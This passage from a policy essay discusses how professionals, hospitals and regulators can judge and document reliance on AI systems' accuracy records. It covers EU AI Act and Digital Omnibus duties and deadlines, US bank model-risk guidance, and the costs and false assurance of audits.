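Professionals should ask for the system's record on cases like theirs. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who cannot judge a claim themselves have a duty to assess its source. A pharmacist with a question about an infant should ask for the system's error rate on infants, and should look the answer up elsewhere if no such rate is available. When pharmacists rely on the system, they should note what it answered, which rule allowed them to accept the answer and anything unusual about the patient. These notes make it possible to find out later whether an error came from the system, the rule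 or the pharmacist.

Regulators should require providers to disclose every test they ran, with errors broken down by class. Independent auditors should draw their own samples, because a provider that picks the cases can pick easy ones. Reports of failures should include how often people used the system.

Redress affects which policy a deployer chooses. If patients bear the cost of errors, accepting every answer costs them $600,000 and the hospital nothing. Accepting by class costs the hospital $40,000 in reviews, so it would save money by accepting every answer, even though that policy is worse overall. If the hospital has to compensate patients, the cheapest policy for it also does the least damage overall.

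### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers much of this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare in the instructions for use how accurate a system is and how they measured its accuracy. According to Yorke's summary of the other duties, providers must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Deployers must give the people who oversee it enough training and authority to overrule it, and must suspend its use in certain dangerous situations.

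Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The weakness of this exemption is that a system's track record can go out of date even if its design stays the same.

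Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, interprets the amended law as requiring providers of AI in some regulated products to monitor performance and report serious incidents from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which products are high-risk do not apply until 2028, so it is unclear how much providers must do now. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

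For many of the listed uses, providers also assess their own compliance, using measures they largely choose themselves. Technical standards were meant to supply more detail, but according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

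Two changes in the Omnibus would help deployers and regulators. The law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider of a system to disclose known failure modes to a company that turns it into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly stated that nobody may use the system that way. It also lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors for the systems the Office supervises. People affected can complain to an authority and, for some decisions, demand an explanation, but neither right guarantees compensation.

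### Bank supervision

American banks have had rules on model records for longer. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* closely matches several elements of the hospital's policy. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, compare its outputs with later outcomes, and do further analysis before using it for a new purpose. The same applies to models they buy, even if the vendor will not share the code. People who did not build the model should challenge it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

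But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. An opinion article in American Banker accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly, but objects that regulators removed it without replacing it.

A framework from the OCC (2026), the regulator of national banks, fills part of the gap. It covers generative AI and agents, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. Examiners can look for a documented purpose, limits on what the system may do, and controls that get stricter as the possible harm increases. By this standard, a simple program that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A reliance policy should follow the same principle. However, Newsroom America reports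 that the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks.

### Cost, barriers to entry and false assurance

Critics usually complain that such rules are costly. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. The EU itself concedes that compliance has been more burdensome than it expected.

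The hospital's weekly audit of 50 answers costs about $104,000 a year, which is easy to justify at 1,000 answers a week. A clinic that accepts only 50 a week would have to check them all, so sampling would save it no work. It could pool results with clinics that use the same version and have similar patients. For low-stakes uses such as sorting letters, a few hundred checked cases a year may be enough, and a regulator that demanded more would be wasting money.

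Testing also favours large companies. A provider that has to show an error rate below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. At $40 each, checking them costs $120,000, and the provider may have to pay again after an update. The Omnibus simplifies paperwork for smaller firms but doesn't reduce the number of cases they need. Publicly funded test collections would help more, because every provider could use them. Somebody would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or providers would train on them.

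The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. A hospital can fill in every line of its policy and still have chosen the wrong class, and staff may trust the system more because it has passed an audit. The hospital can reduce this risk by using independent sampling, listing untested properties, and comparing the audit's results with complaints and incidents that reach it by other routes. These measures don't protect against an error too rare for the audit to find. If one such error would be catastrophic, the hospital needs a safeguard that works even when the answer is wrong, such as a pharmacy system that blocks the most dangerous drug combinations whatever the AI recommends.
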